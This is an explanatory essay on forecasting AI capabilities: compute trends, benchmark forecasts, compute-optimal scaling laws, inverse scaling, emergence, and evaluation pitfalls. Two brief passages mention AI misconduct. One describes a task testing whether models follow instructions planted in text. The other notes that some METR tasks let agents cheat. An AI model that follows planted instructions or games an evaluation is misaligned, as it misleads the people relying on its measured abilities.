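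OpenAI did not forecast these values. It wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but that it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon. Its own figures suggested a limit, though. The hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. A $5 million cost that doubled every 3.4 months would reach $1 trillion in five years, by 2023. Cheaper chips could have delayed this only slightly. Within months of OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) examined what such fast growth would lead to in *Interpreting AI compute trends*.

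*“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* reports less than one doubling of training compute between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) traced the problem partly to the data. OpenAI had fitted one line to 15 systems. With 123 systems, Sevilla and colleagues found what looked like two trends, one for ordinary models and one for far larger models that companies began to train in late 2015. A single line from the ordinary models to the very large ones is steeper than either trend.

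A backtest in 2018 might not have exposed the problem, because the result depends on the compute estimate for a single system, AlphaGo Zero. From AlexNet to GNMT, Google's translation system of September 2016, compute doubled about every three and a half months. Extending that rate to October 2017 gives about 8 × 10^22 operations. OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero is within a factor of two of this, so the trend would have passed. But Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 operations, about 230 times less than OpenAI's figure. By Epoch AI's estimate, GNMT still held the compute record in October 2017, and the forecast was 13 times too high. The two estimates may differ because OpenAI and Epoch AI counted the simulated games differently, and those games used most of the system's compute.

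Correcting the trend led to an error in the opposite direction. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that compute for the largest models doubled every 9.9 months, though they warned that the apparent slowdown could be noise. Extrapolating at that rate from GPT-3 in May 2020 gives about 3 × 10^24 operations for March 2023, a sixth of what GPT-4 took.

Epoch AI later showed that extrapolating from GPT-3 at four to five times a year gives almost exactly GPT-4's training compute. But it had estimated that rate from data that included GPT-4, so the agreement is weak evidence that the extrapolation is reliable. Its better check used only models from before GPT-3. Their training compute grew by 3.2 times a year for notable models in general and 6.9 times for the largest, which gives between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 operations for March 2023. That range contains the right answer, but its upper end is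 about nine times its lower end.

### How forecasts of benchmark scores turned out

Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks in 2021. The forecasters expected the best system to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by mid-2022. The measured score was 50%.

A larger group did much better three years later. In a survey by the AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error on a benchmark was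 for Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, with a forecast of 62% and a result of 82%. Some respondents had thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on hacking.

The forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was too optimistic, as the measured score was 80.9%. One argument for the forecast was that once scores are rising steeply, they tend to climb quickly towards a benchmark's upper limit. But 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark, so a single model would have needed to solve slightly more problems than all of those models combined.

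Forecasts of wider effects were worse. The respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting value, but even with a correct one, the growth of two to three times a year that many had in mind would have led to $19 billion at most. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological and similar weapons, which it did.

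Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, *AI 2027*, so a year of real time covered about eight months of the scenario. The prediction for SWE-bench Verified was again far too high. The scenario had the score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

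That overall grade depends on several choices. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results within each category first, because seven of their 15 predictions concerned compute. Averaging all the predictions equally gives 0.75. The steep curve for 80% time horizons, which reached four hours by the end of 2025, was a graphing error. Real progress was 0.66 times as fast as that curve but 1.04 times as fast as the intended one. They raised the overall figure to about 0.75 in July. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 0.7 to 0.9. Some of that apparent improvement comes from leaving out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss.

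By October 2026, most forecasts looked too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

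Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most but still underestimated progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models reached 94% in September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but the score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Todd also predicted that the 80% time horizon would be six hours at the end of 2026, though, and that forecast appears to be on track.

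Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and many of the forecasts ended up halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise from 10% to 12% as equal to one from 2% to 4%, though the second is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%.

Using odds corrects this second mistake. A score of 80% means four problems solved for every one missed, so the odds are 4, while a score of 50% has odds of 1. The table shows the larger of the measured and forecast odds divided by the smaller.

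| Forecast | Expected | Measured | Error in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, mid-2022, Steinhardt's contest | 13% | 50% | 6.7 times too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025, *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% | 1.9 times too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025, AI Digest | 88% | 80.9% | 1.7 times too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, early 2026, Pimpale and colleagues | 85% | 80.9% | 1.3 times too high |
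| OSWorld, end of 2025, AI Digest | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8 times too low |
| Cybench, end of 2025, AI Digest | 62% | 82% | 2.8 times too low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025, AI Digest | 40% | 40.7% | almost none |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026, Todd | 32% | 94% by September | 33 times too low |

The table contains errors in both directions, but all three overestimates concern the same benchmark at nearly the same time. The underestimates are not independent either, because forecasters who doubted in 2025 that the faster trend would last were bound to be too low on many questions at once. Eight forecasts like these provide perhaps three or four independent observations.

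### Whether inputs and scores go wrong in different ways

Forecasts of inputs such as compute have been wrong in both directions, so the record does not support a rule that forecasters overestimate inputs and underestimate scores. OpenAI's compute trend was far too steep, while the large-model trend of Sevilla and colleagues was too shallow. Revenue, which pays for much of the compute, beat nearly every forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had already reached $100 billion by July.

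The errors differ in size. Compute has no upper limit, so a wrong doubling time compounds into an error of a factor of thousands. A percentage can be wrong by at most 100 points, and in practice by much less near the ceiling, so a four-point error can look like success even when the forecaster has misjudged the pace. Converting both kinds of error into time makes them easier to compare. The 3.4-month trend reaches GPT-4's compute in October 2019, nearly three and a half years early, while Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was more than three years late.

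Forecasters can also check the causes of growth in inputs separately. In 2018, for example, they could use OpenAI's hardware figures to ask whether anyone could pay for the next ten doublings of compute. Compute has been one of the steadier trends since 2022. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to early 2022, and Epoch AI found growth of 4.4 times a year among those released in the following two years, though the 90% interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8. Lifland and Kokotajlo likewise found compute mostly on pace in 2025, except possibly for the largest single training run. Nothing similar limited FrontierMath scores, which a new training method could raise within months.

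### Widening the interval

Even experienced forecasters publish ranges that are too narrow. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts several times in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that AI agents had improved at coding faster than expected, and shortened its estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) inferred from a METR report that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, the project's most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. METR's estimate is rough, but the forecast range was still too narrow, because it left out what became the best estimate of the current speed-up within three months.

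A simple correction uses two ranges. The backtest error at the same distance ahead as the forecast gives the range if the trend continues. Recalculating the forecast with a slope one third as steep, and again with one three times as steep, gives the range if the trend breaks. The factor of three comes from the two largest failures of fitted trends described here. Compute after 2017 grew at 0.37 times the fitted pace, and the leading ECI score rose 2.7 times as fast after September 2024 as the line for non-reasoning models implied. Halving and doubling the slope would have missed both. Since these cases determined the factor, they can't also count as a test of it. Progress on FrontierMath was about four times as fast as Todd expected, which falls outside even this range, though Todd's forecast came from judgement and not from a fitted line.

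GPT-6 Astra had an ECI score of 166 in September 2026, and the fitted slope of 14 points a year gives a central forecast of 180 for September 2027. Epoch AI's margin of 4.5 points, if it still applies a year ahead, gives a range of about 175 to 185. Using the slower and faster slopes with the same margin widens the range to about 166 to 213. The range extends further above the central forecast than below it because tripling a slope adds more points than dividing it by three removes.

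Which range to use depends on how often trends break. The measures Epoch AI studied had one clear break in the roughly three and a half years after the start of 2023. At that rate, the chance of a break is about 7% in three months and 25% in a year. If every break leads to a miss, a nominal 90% interval contains the result about 84% of the time at three months but only 68% at one year. The narrow range is therefore tolerable for the next model release, but the wide one better reflects the uncertainty in next year's budget or safety plan.

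Changing the pace of exponential growth by a factor of three in either direction greatly changes the forecast. A time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows about sevenfold in a year. At one third of that pace it slightly less than doubles, and at three times the pace it grows more than 300-fold. A forecaster may reasonably use a smaller factor for a measure whose pace has varied less over a long record. METR's estimated doubling times, for example, have varied by a factor of only a little over two. A factor of two would give growth of between 2.6-fold and about 50-fold over the year.

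For a single benchmark, the odds in the table are a rougher guide. Five of the eight forecasts were within a factor of two, and seven were within a factor of seven. A forecast of 60% a year ahead should therefore come with a range of about 43% to 75% for a somewhat better than even chance of being right, or about 18% to 91% for a chance closer to 90%. If flawed problems limit the highest achievable score to 90%, the forecaster should compute the odds from 90% rather than 100%. This matters most for high scores, such as those on SWE-bench Verified.

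Raising the central estimate as well, after two years of forecasts that were too low, can make forecasts worse. In 2018, it would have worsened an already bad forecast of the compute trend. When it is unclear which of two trends will continue, splitting the difference, as Todd's halfway forecasts did, gives a value that matches neither trend. It is better to publish both values with a probability for each and change the probabilities as new models arrive.

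## Predicting a large model from small ones, then training it

Extrapolating from small models to a large one trained with the same recipe allows a more controlled test than forecasting over time. Only the scale changes, so if the prediction fails, either the formula was wrong or the small models were a poor guide.

### The loss formula

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

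L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters in the model (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because the preceding text doesn't fully determine what comes next. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to its limited training data. A and B set how large these terms are, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

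Researchers estimate the five constants from finished runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) is a replication by Epoch AI in which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues read the results of 240 of Hoffmann's runs off a published chart. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 100 million parameters, N^α is about 606, so the size term is 482.01/606, or 0.796. If the model trains on 2 billion tokens, the data term is 0.826, and the predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.796 + 0.826 = 3.44. The table adds two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, which used about the same training compute.

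| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small example | 100 million | 2 billion | 0.796 | 0.826 | 3.44 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute C for N parameters and D tokens is roughly 6ND, and with fixed compute a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Gopher's size term is smaller than Chinchilla's, but its data term is so much larger that its predicted loss is higher. The formula gives the lowest loss when model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which is C^0.51 with these constants. With ten times the compute, the model should then be about 3.3 times larger and train on about 3.1 times as much data, which removes about a third of the loss above E.

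E is the hardest constant to estimate, because small models' losses are far above it. In Hoffmann and colleagues' own fit, it is 1.69 instead of 1.82. Both fits predict a loss of 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. For Chinchilla, which took about 5,000 times as much compute to train, they predict 1.92 and 1.97, respectively. That difference is twice Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher.

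Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, saw the same effect when they estimated one scaling law several times from separate samples of 128 runs with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, where the prediction depends mostly on E. The researchers got good results extrapolating to models about ten times larger, and they advise against choosing between two designs by their extrapolated final losses.

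### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known successful prediction is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained smaller models with the same methods, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted the law L = aC^b + c to them, where L is the final loss, C is the training compute and c is the irreducible loss. It then used the law to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started and used no partial results from that run.

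The measured loss lay on the curve. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) notes that the points on OpenAI's chart span about ten orders of magnitude of compute, so the curve was supported by measurements over a wide range. But OpenAI published only the chart, without the size of the error, and no outsider could repeat the test.

The second prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI did not predict the share of problems solved. It estimated each problem's pass rate, meaning the share of attempts that succeed, and averaged the logarithms of these rates. The average followed a power law:

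−mean(log pass rate) = q · C^(−k)

Here q and k are positive constants. Suppose that k is 0.2 and that the left side is 4 for a model with a thousandth of the large model's compute. Increasing compute a thousandfold divides the left side by about four, to 1, so the geometric mean of the pass rates rises from about 2% to 37%. A test that gave each small model one attempt per problem would record mostly failures, even though the logarithm of the pass rate improves steadily.

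A pass rate close to zero is very hard to estimate, so OpenAI restricted the method to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI chose to show. The predictions for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

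This result is good evidence that a developer can predict steady improvement at things small models already do occasionally. Because the method excludes problems that small models can't solve, it provides little evidence about abilities they lack, which matter most in a safety forecast. OpenAI wrote that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

The loss prediction also holds only for one training recipe. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that, because of better algorithms, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. A curve fitted to one year's recipe will therefore tend to overestimate the loss of later models. In 2026, OpenAI's models departed from their earlier loss trend.

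### Larger models or more data

The first well-known scaling laws for language models included a rule for dividing compute between model size and data, and developers followed it for two years before a direct test contradicted it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. Extra compute should therefore go mostly into larger models. Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, excluding the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers. GPT-3 later had 175 billion parameters and Gopher 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

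Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split in three ways. First they took the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute. Then they fixed compute and varied model size. Finally they fitted the loss formula.

| Estimate | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |
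| Hoffmann and colleagues, lowest loss at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed compute | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, loss formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected loss formula | 0.51 | 0.49 |

When compute grows ten-thousandfold, an exponent of 0.73 implies a model about 830 times larger, while 0.50 implies one 100 times larger. The two rules could therefore give similar sizes for small models but very different sizes for large ones.

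Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that the best model size for Gopher's compute was 40 to 70 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on more than four times as much data as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla did better on 51 subjects and worse on four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

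The comparison settled the practical question, since Chinchilla was clearly better than Gopher for the same compute at a quarter of the size. It cannot distinguish an exponent of 0.50 from 0.46, because it involves only two large models. It was also not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla used a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), which Hoffmann and colleagues report improved both its loss and its task scores.

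### Why the first rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it during a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same long schedule for runs of every length. Later experiments showed that other causes mattered more.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed to the embedding parameters, which Kaplan and colleagues had not counted. These are a negligible share of a large model, but by Pearce and Song's formula they make up half of a model with 20 million parameters. When Pearce and Song left them out of Hoffmann's loss formula and restricted model sizes to Kaplan's range, the exponent for model size rose from 0.46 to 0.74 with the original constants, and from 0.51 to 0.78 with the corrected ones. They also trained five tiny models,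 which gave an exponent of 0.49 with the embedding counted and 0.74 without it.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the set-up step by step, in more than 900 training runs. The table shows the paper's exponents for model size on one of two datasets, and the other gave similar results.

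| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Also counts the compute of the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortens the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matches the fall in the learning rate to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tunes the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The first row reproduces the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues found before an adjustment lowered it to 0.73. Kaplan and colleagues made the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises, so long that some small models would ideally have finished training before it ended. The schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues suspected changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the last row matches their rule without that schedule.

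These flaws distorted the results for small models far more than for large ones, so the fitted line had the wrong slope. The extrapolation could be wrong even if every loss in Kaplan's data was accurate, because the small models were not as good as models of their size could be.

Lourie and colleagues tested how much tuning a scaling law needs. With four combinations of training settings for each model size, they saw no law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. The way they counted parameters made little difference, which suggests that Pearce and Song's explanation depends on the particular range of sizes and method of fitting. Small models need so many trials because good settings are rarer for them. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best loss for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28% for models with 134 million. These trials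 take little compute, since one run of a billion-parameter model uses as much as 65,536 runs of a model with 4 million.

### An error in the better rule

One of Hoffmann's three estimates was wrong too. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that the confidence interval for the exponent in the fitted loss formula, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow. Such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. The fit also implied that a model on Chinchilla's scale should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio Chinchilla actually had.

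Hoffmann's team confirmed that the fitting procedure had stopped too early because their program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. The published paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone changes the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods.

The rule remained credible because two other estimates and a trained model also supported it. A developer who had relied on the faulty fit alone would have trained a model that was too small. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) reports that researchers still commonly use the same fitting method, including a grid of starting values that Hoffmann and colleagues chose by rule of thumb.

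### When larger models did worse

The dispute over model size concerned how fast loss improves, but on some tasks even the direction of a trend has proved unreliable. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that it received 99 submissions and that 11 tasks won prizes. The organisers tested them on models spanning five orders of magnitude of training compute, including private models that contestants could not use to select their examples.

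In one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was a good decision. In the worked examples before the question, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The question is then about someone who took a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and won. The right answer is that the bet was a mistake. Small models guess at random, while larger ones pick up the misleading pattern and judge the bet by its outcome. Accuracy fell below chance at around 10^22 operations of training compute.

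*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times the compute of any model in the contest. Scores still declined steadily with scale on only four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 also reversed the decline on Hindsight Neglect.

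McKenzie and colleagues point out that, despite the reversal, large PaLM models still did worse than small ones on three of the six U-shaped tasks. GPT-4 also did badly on one of those three, in which the model has to end a famous quotation in an unfamiliar way. Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse, as it did on a task that tests whether models ignore instructions planted in a text.

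Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task, which medium-sized models learn to do and large models can tell apart from the real task. They did not test this explanation, but a related experiment fits it. When they added one solved example to the prompt, the steady decline disappeared in all four remaining tasks, with three becoming U-shaped and one becoming flat. The decline therefore depended partly on how the models were prompted.

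The contest showed that a trend across five orders of magnitude, confirmed on several model families, can reverse within the next factor of five. People searched for such declines deliberately, so the results don't show how common they are.

### Why loss is easier to predict than a task score

Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, and every small gain in the probability the model assigns to a correct token lowers it. But most task scores count only complete successes. Suppose all ten tokens of an answer have to be right, and the model's errors are independent.

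| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 97% | 0.03 | 74% |

Someone who saw only the last column would think the ability appeared suddenly between the second and third models. Converting a loss forecast into a score also magnifies errors. If the model's true chance of getting each token right is 93% and the forecast is 90%, the forecast score is 35% and the measured score is 48%.

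Multiple-choice questions cause a different problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A model gets a question right if it gives the right option a higher probability than each wrong one. Suppose a small model gives the right option 30% and the most likely wrong option 25%, while a larger model gives them 40% and 45%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to predict how probability shifts among the wrong options, which the loss on the right answer doesn't measure.

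### Whether sudden abilities are real

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. According to the paper, extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed this in 2023. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they argued that many of the jumps come from the scoring. When they replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, most of the curves became smooth, though they accepted that some jumps might be real.

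Others have found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, compared partly trained models on MMLU and a similar test, using accuracy, the probability of the right answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities. All three began to improve markedly only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the statistical test in the 2023 paper because that test would not count scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% across a series of models as a jump.

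Chance can also decide whether a model acquires an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined models that learn addition and differ only in the random numbers used in training. Their results fell into two clusters, even when the researchers replaced the pass mark with a continuous measure, the model's largest loss on any single token. A forecaster who trains one model of each size could mistake luck for an effect of scale.

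The best evidence that some jumps in ability can be predicted comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), by Ruan and colleagues. They tested many more models on four BIG-bench tasks that earlier researchers had labelled emergent, and found that the jumps were smooth S-shaped curves. With a general measure of ability derived from other benchmarks, they could often use data from models that scored only slightly above chance to predict where scores would rise. Training compute was a much worse predictor than this measure.

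For a forecaster, whether small models show any signs of a coming jump matters more than what causes it. If a small model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a developer can measure that rate and extrapolate it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. If every attempt fails, or success depends on the luck of a training run, a smoother score may not help. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), an early attempt at such predictions, fitted curves to emergent tasks but did not claim it could predict them.

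### How often task scores follow a line

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, measured how often the simplest method works. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task scores to loss by the formula

y = a · e^(c·x) + b

where y is the task score, x is the loss on a chosen set of texts, and a, b and c are fitted constants. If the formula holds, scores lie on a straight line once the forecaster has transformed the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, came close to such a line. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

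The figure depends on the models and test conditions. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten of the tasks with results from a second study and found clearly different trends on three. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, followed a clean curve in one study and changed direction in the other, which used fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might also look regular with a wider range of models or a better way of scoring. Still, a developer who picks a task without checking it first has no good reason to expect a linear trend.

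Even the choice of texts for measuring loss can change the result. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on ordinary web text, models trained on one dataset looked better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than models trained on another. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. The same loss seems to indicate the same ability only among models trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues rely on this regularity in their 2026 experiments, where models of two designs trained on the same data fell on a common curve for several easy tasks.

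### Where prediction of task scores stands

Newer methods do better on average. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark scores directly from the pretraining budget, without first predicting the loss. It finds that scores scale predictably on several popular benchmarks, and it extends its formula to different ratios of tokens to parameters and to coding tests that allow repeated attempts. This approach avoids the error in converting loss into a score, but the developer still has to choose the right curve for each task.

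*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the records of many openly available models instead of choosing a curve to fit. The network predicts how a model's accuracy will develop from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, and it also worked on model families and tasks it had not seen in training. Pimpale and colleagues found much larger errors, of 8 to 20 points, when they predicted leading models from release dates or compute. But the network has an easier problem because it can use a record of earlier accuracy, whereas OpenAI had no results from GPT-4's run when it predicted the loss. The network's error on a particular task of interest could also be much larger than its average over the 66 tasks.

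A developer can also predict a smoother quantity, such as the loss on the correct answers to a particular test. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that this loss may not track the performance people care about, and that the method requires a fixed set of possible answers. A software project that an agent works on for hours has no such set.

In October 2026, Lourie and colleagues still judged scaling laws for task scores unreliable. They consider small experiments useful for comparing two model designs on the same data, because the design that needs less compute to reach a given loss should also need less to reach the same abilities. If the training data changes too, developers can't rely on that inference, and small runs predict large ones only to a limited extent.

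A developer can test whether a particular task is predictable before paying for the large run. In their own comparison of designs, Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to models of 4 and 34 million parameters and checked it on models of 134 million. The same kind of backtest works for a task score. If the prediction is wrong for the largest of the small models, the developer has little reason to trust it for a model a thousand times larger. If the prediction is right, the developer can extrapolate with more confidence, although the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks would have passed a check like this just before their trends reversed.

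## Making the measurement trustworthy

All these checks rely on the measured score, which is often wrong. A measurement can refute a trend only if its error is smaller than the gap between the forecast and the result. Evaluators therefore have to look for anything that could have lowered or raised the score or changed the scale.

### Scores that are too low

A model may fail a test because the evaluators did not get its best work out of it. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, budget and extra training to get that work. Weak elicitation can halve a score, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified.

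METR tunes its setup on a small development set before the main test. It chooses a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model on a separate, larger set, several times per task. Tuning on the test tasks would favour whichever setup did well on them by chance, making the score too high.

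Scaffolds seem to matter less on METR's tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. When METR moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it compared five models on the same tasks. The table shows their 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
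| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

METR compared the scores task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. It reported no significant difference for Sonnet 4.5, even though that model's horizon was a third longer with Inspect, so a change of that size can be noise. The April 2026 forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argued that METR was underestimating models because it did not test them in Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools. The post was later corrected because METR had tested both and found no significant difference.

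A token budget that is too small has a similar effect. Suppose an agent could solve 60% of eight-hour tasks with unlimited tokens, but a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded reach the limit first. The measured success rate is then 45%, which moves the 50% horizon from above eight hours to below it. Evaluators can detect this problem when many failed runs end at the limit, or when raising the limit raises the score. METR checks for it after each evaluation. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) warns that a fixed budget can also change the order of the models, because some gain more than others from extra tokens. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing scores at several budgets.

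Broken tasks are common even in careful suites. When METR revised its first suite of 170 tasks, it changed or removed nearly a third of them, redefining 40 and dropping another 15. These tasks generally had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or easy ways for an agent to cheat. One sign of a broken task is that every model fails it, including models that solve harder tasks of the same kind. Broken tasks most distort forecasts about very reliable performance. If 2% of short tasks are impossible to pass, no model can succeed on 99% of them, so every model's 99% horizon will appear to be zero. This sensitivity is one reason METR does not report 99% horizons.

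### Scores that are too high

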